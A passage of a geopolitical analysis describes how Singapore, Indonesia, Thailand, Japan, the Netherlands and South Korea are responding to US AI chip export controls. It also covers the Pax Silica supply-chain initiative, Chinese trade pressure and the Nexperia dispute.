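Singapore's case is different because most of the chips sold through it are never shipped there. In 2025 it accounted for 22 percent of Nvidia's revenue, but only 1 percent of the chips were used there, according to *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use* (Tham, 2026). The prime minister, Lawrence Wong, expected some loss of trade but thought it manageable. He cared more about the chips that local companies and data centres use. Singapore says it doesn't enforce other countries' export controls, but it will help American officials make checks and will punish companies that use Singapore to evade the rules. In return it wants "trusted access" to American technology, and the two governments have agreed to work out practical arrangements.

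Indonesia's digital affairs minister, Meutya Hafid, asked data-centre operators to find out who their customers are and how they use the computing power. The government also plans to agree on a position across its ministries and talk to Washington about how licensing will work. Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, said he looked forward to working with Indonesia and Singapore on secure exports, but that only trusted partners would keep their access (Antara News' *US ready to build secure AI export framework with Indonesia* (2026)).

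Thai officials have expressed the least concern. The Board of Investment said the rule would not affect Thailand because its main digital investors are American (Bangkokbiznews' *‘BOI’ มั่นใจสหรัฐคุมส่งออกชิปไม่กระทบไทย ชี้อนุมัติโครงการคุณภาพ* (2026)). The central bank expected a limited impact. But Thailand Business News' *US AI Chip Curbs Put Thailand’s 750-Billion-Baht Data Centre Pipeline* (2026) warned that planned projects worth more than $20 billion could suffer because of the rule's effect on their Chinese customers. Garcia Herrero's estimate supports that concern, so the rule could hurt Thailand even if American investors are unaffected.

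American cloud companies could gain from the rule because they don't need the new country licences. They can get chips sooner than local competitors and may take over space that Chinese tenants leave. The Nation Thailand's *US AI chip rules for 5 countries due Nov 19* (2026) made the same point about Thailand. Local companies will have to wait for permission even if they have no Chinese customers, which gives them a reason to see the rule as protection for American business.

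### Pax Silica

The United States is also trying to organise its partners through Pax Silica, a group it launched in December 2025 to secure the AI supply chain, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. The first signatories included Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain, Israel and Australia. By June 2026 the group had 24 members, according to 中央社 CNA's *美主導矽盛世倡議成員增至24個 聚焦AI供應鏈安全* (2026).

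Members of the US-led Pax Silica initiative promise to reduce their dependence on unreliable suppliers, protect sensitive technology and look for joint projects. India and other members also signed a further statement of these aims, the San Francisco Declaration (Free Press Journal's *India Joins US-Led Pax Silica Initiative, Signs San Francisco Declaration*). These political promises carry no quotas or penalties. At the June summit, a senior American diplomat said advanced chips and AI infrastructure must stay in the hands of trusted partners, according to Focus Taiwan's *U.S. urges trusted partners to safeguard AI technologies at summit* (2026).

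Membership has not guaranteed that trust. Singapore signed at the start, and eleven months later Washington named it among five countries with a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. The group may help members find investors and mineral suppliers, but so far it has not given them a dependable exemption from export controls.

Taiwan makes most of the chips that the group wants to secure, but it attended the June summit as a non-signatory. It probably remains outside because most members don't recognise it as a state and signing beside it could bring retaliation from Beijing. In January 2026, Taiwan and the United States signed a separate joint statement supporting the declaration. This lets Taiwan take part in the group's work, but with less say than the members over what the group decides.

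### Pressure from Beijing

China has made it harder for allies to cooperate with Washington. On 3 July 2023, three days after the Dutch published their export controls on chipmaking tools, China announced that exports of gallium and germanium to any country would require a licence. According to Bloomberg, Toyota privately told Japanese officials in 2024 that China might cut off critical minerals if Japan tightened its own controls.

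The Nexperia dispute showed how quickly such costs can spread. Nexperia, based in Nijmegen, the Netherlands, makes simple chips that carmakers use in huge numbers. It makes many of the wafers in Europe but packages about 70 percent of its chips in China. The United States put Nexperia's Chinese owner, Wingtech, on the Entity List in December 2024, and the Affiliates Rule of September 2025 then threatened to extend the restrictions to Nexperia.

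On 30 September the Dutch government used a 1952 emergency law to take power over Nexperia's major decisions, and an Amsterdam court soon suspended the company's Chinese chief executive. The government said it feared he was moving technology and production out of Europe. Court papers showed that American officials had warned the Dutch in June that he would almost certainly have to leave if Nexperia wanted an exemption from the coming rule. The Dutch denied acting under American pressure. Their concerns about the company may have been real, but the American rule made it urgent to act on them.

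An American rule helped to start a crisis in Europe's car industry. China blocked exports of Nexperia's finished chips on 4 October, Honda stopped production at a Mexican factory, and European carmakers warned of shutdowns. The crisis eased when China agreed to let shipments resume as part of the truce between Trump and Xi. The Dutch suspended their order on 19 November, but Nexperia's Dutch and Chinese operations kept fighting over control and wafer supplies.

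China has put even more pressure on Japan, mainly because of Japan's position on Taiwan rather than chips. In November 2025 Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, said that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could threaten Japan's survival, a legal condition for using its armed forces. In January 2026 China banned exports of goods with both civilian and military uses to Japan's military and to anyone who might strengthen it. The next month it blacklisted 20 Japanese companies and institutions. Loosening Japan's controls on chipmaking machines would therefore probably not end these measures.

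### Closer to Washington, or further away?

Japan has moved closest to Washington, mostly because it fears China. The chip controls have strained the relationship by threatening Tokyo Electron's sales, but Chinese pressure gives Japan more reason to want American protection.

The Netherlands has cooperated with the controls on chipmaking machines but has grown warier of how Washington makes its decisions. ASML's monopoly on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines puts the Dutch in an unusually strong position, because the United States can't replace the company and needs its machines for the new fabs in Arizona. If Congress forces the Dutch to go further, they will probably comply and then look for ways to make ASML less exposed to American law.

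South Korea has complied with the controls because it had little choice. Its memory makers need American machines and customers, and the yearly approvals give Washington lasting influence over their Chinese plants. The controls have pushed Korean investment away from China, but South Korea has little confidence in American promises because Washington withdrew a permission that was supposed to have no end date.

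Singapore is working more closely with American inspectors, and Indonesia seems willing to do the same. Thailand hopes its American investors will spare it a difficult choice. Malaysia is the most divided, because it is prepared to police American chips but wants to keep Chinese investment. All four governments responded with talks and stricter checks, and none has announced retaliation. They need Nvidia's chips now, and China has too few good chips to offer instead. If Huawei eventually has enough to export, the US licence requirement could push some data centres in these countries towards Chinese hardware.

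Tariffs make cooperation with allies and partners harder. Hsiao (2026) reported in *Japan, Korea, and Taiwan face fresh 10-12.5% US tariffs* that in July 2026 Washington imposed duties of 10 to 12.5 percent on goods from much of Asia, including Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, because they had not banned products of forced labour. The United States is therefore charging higher duties on goods from countries that are giving up sales to China at its request.
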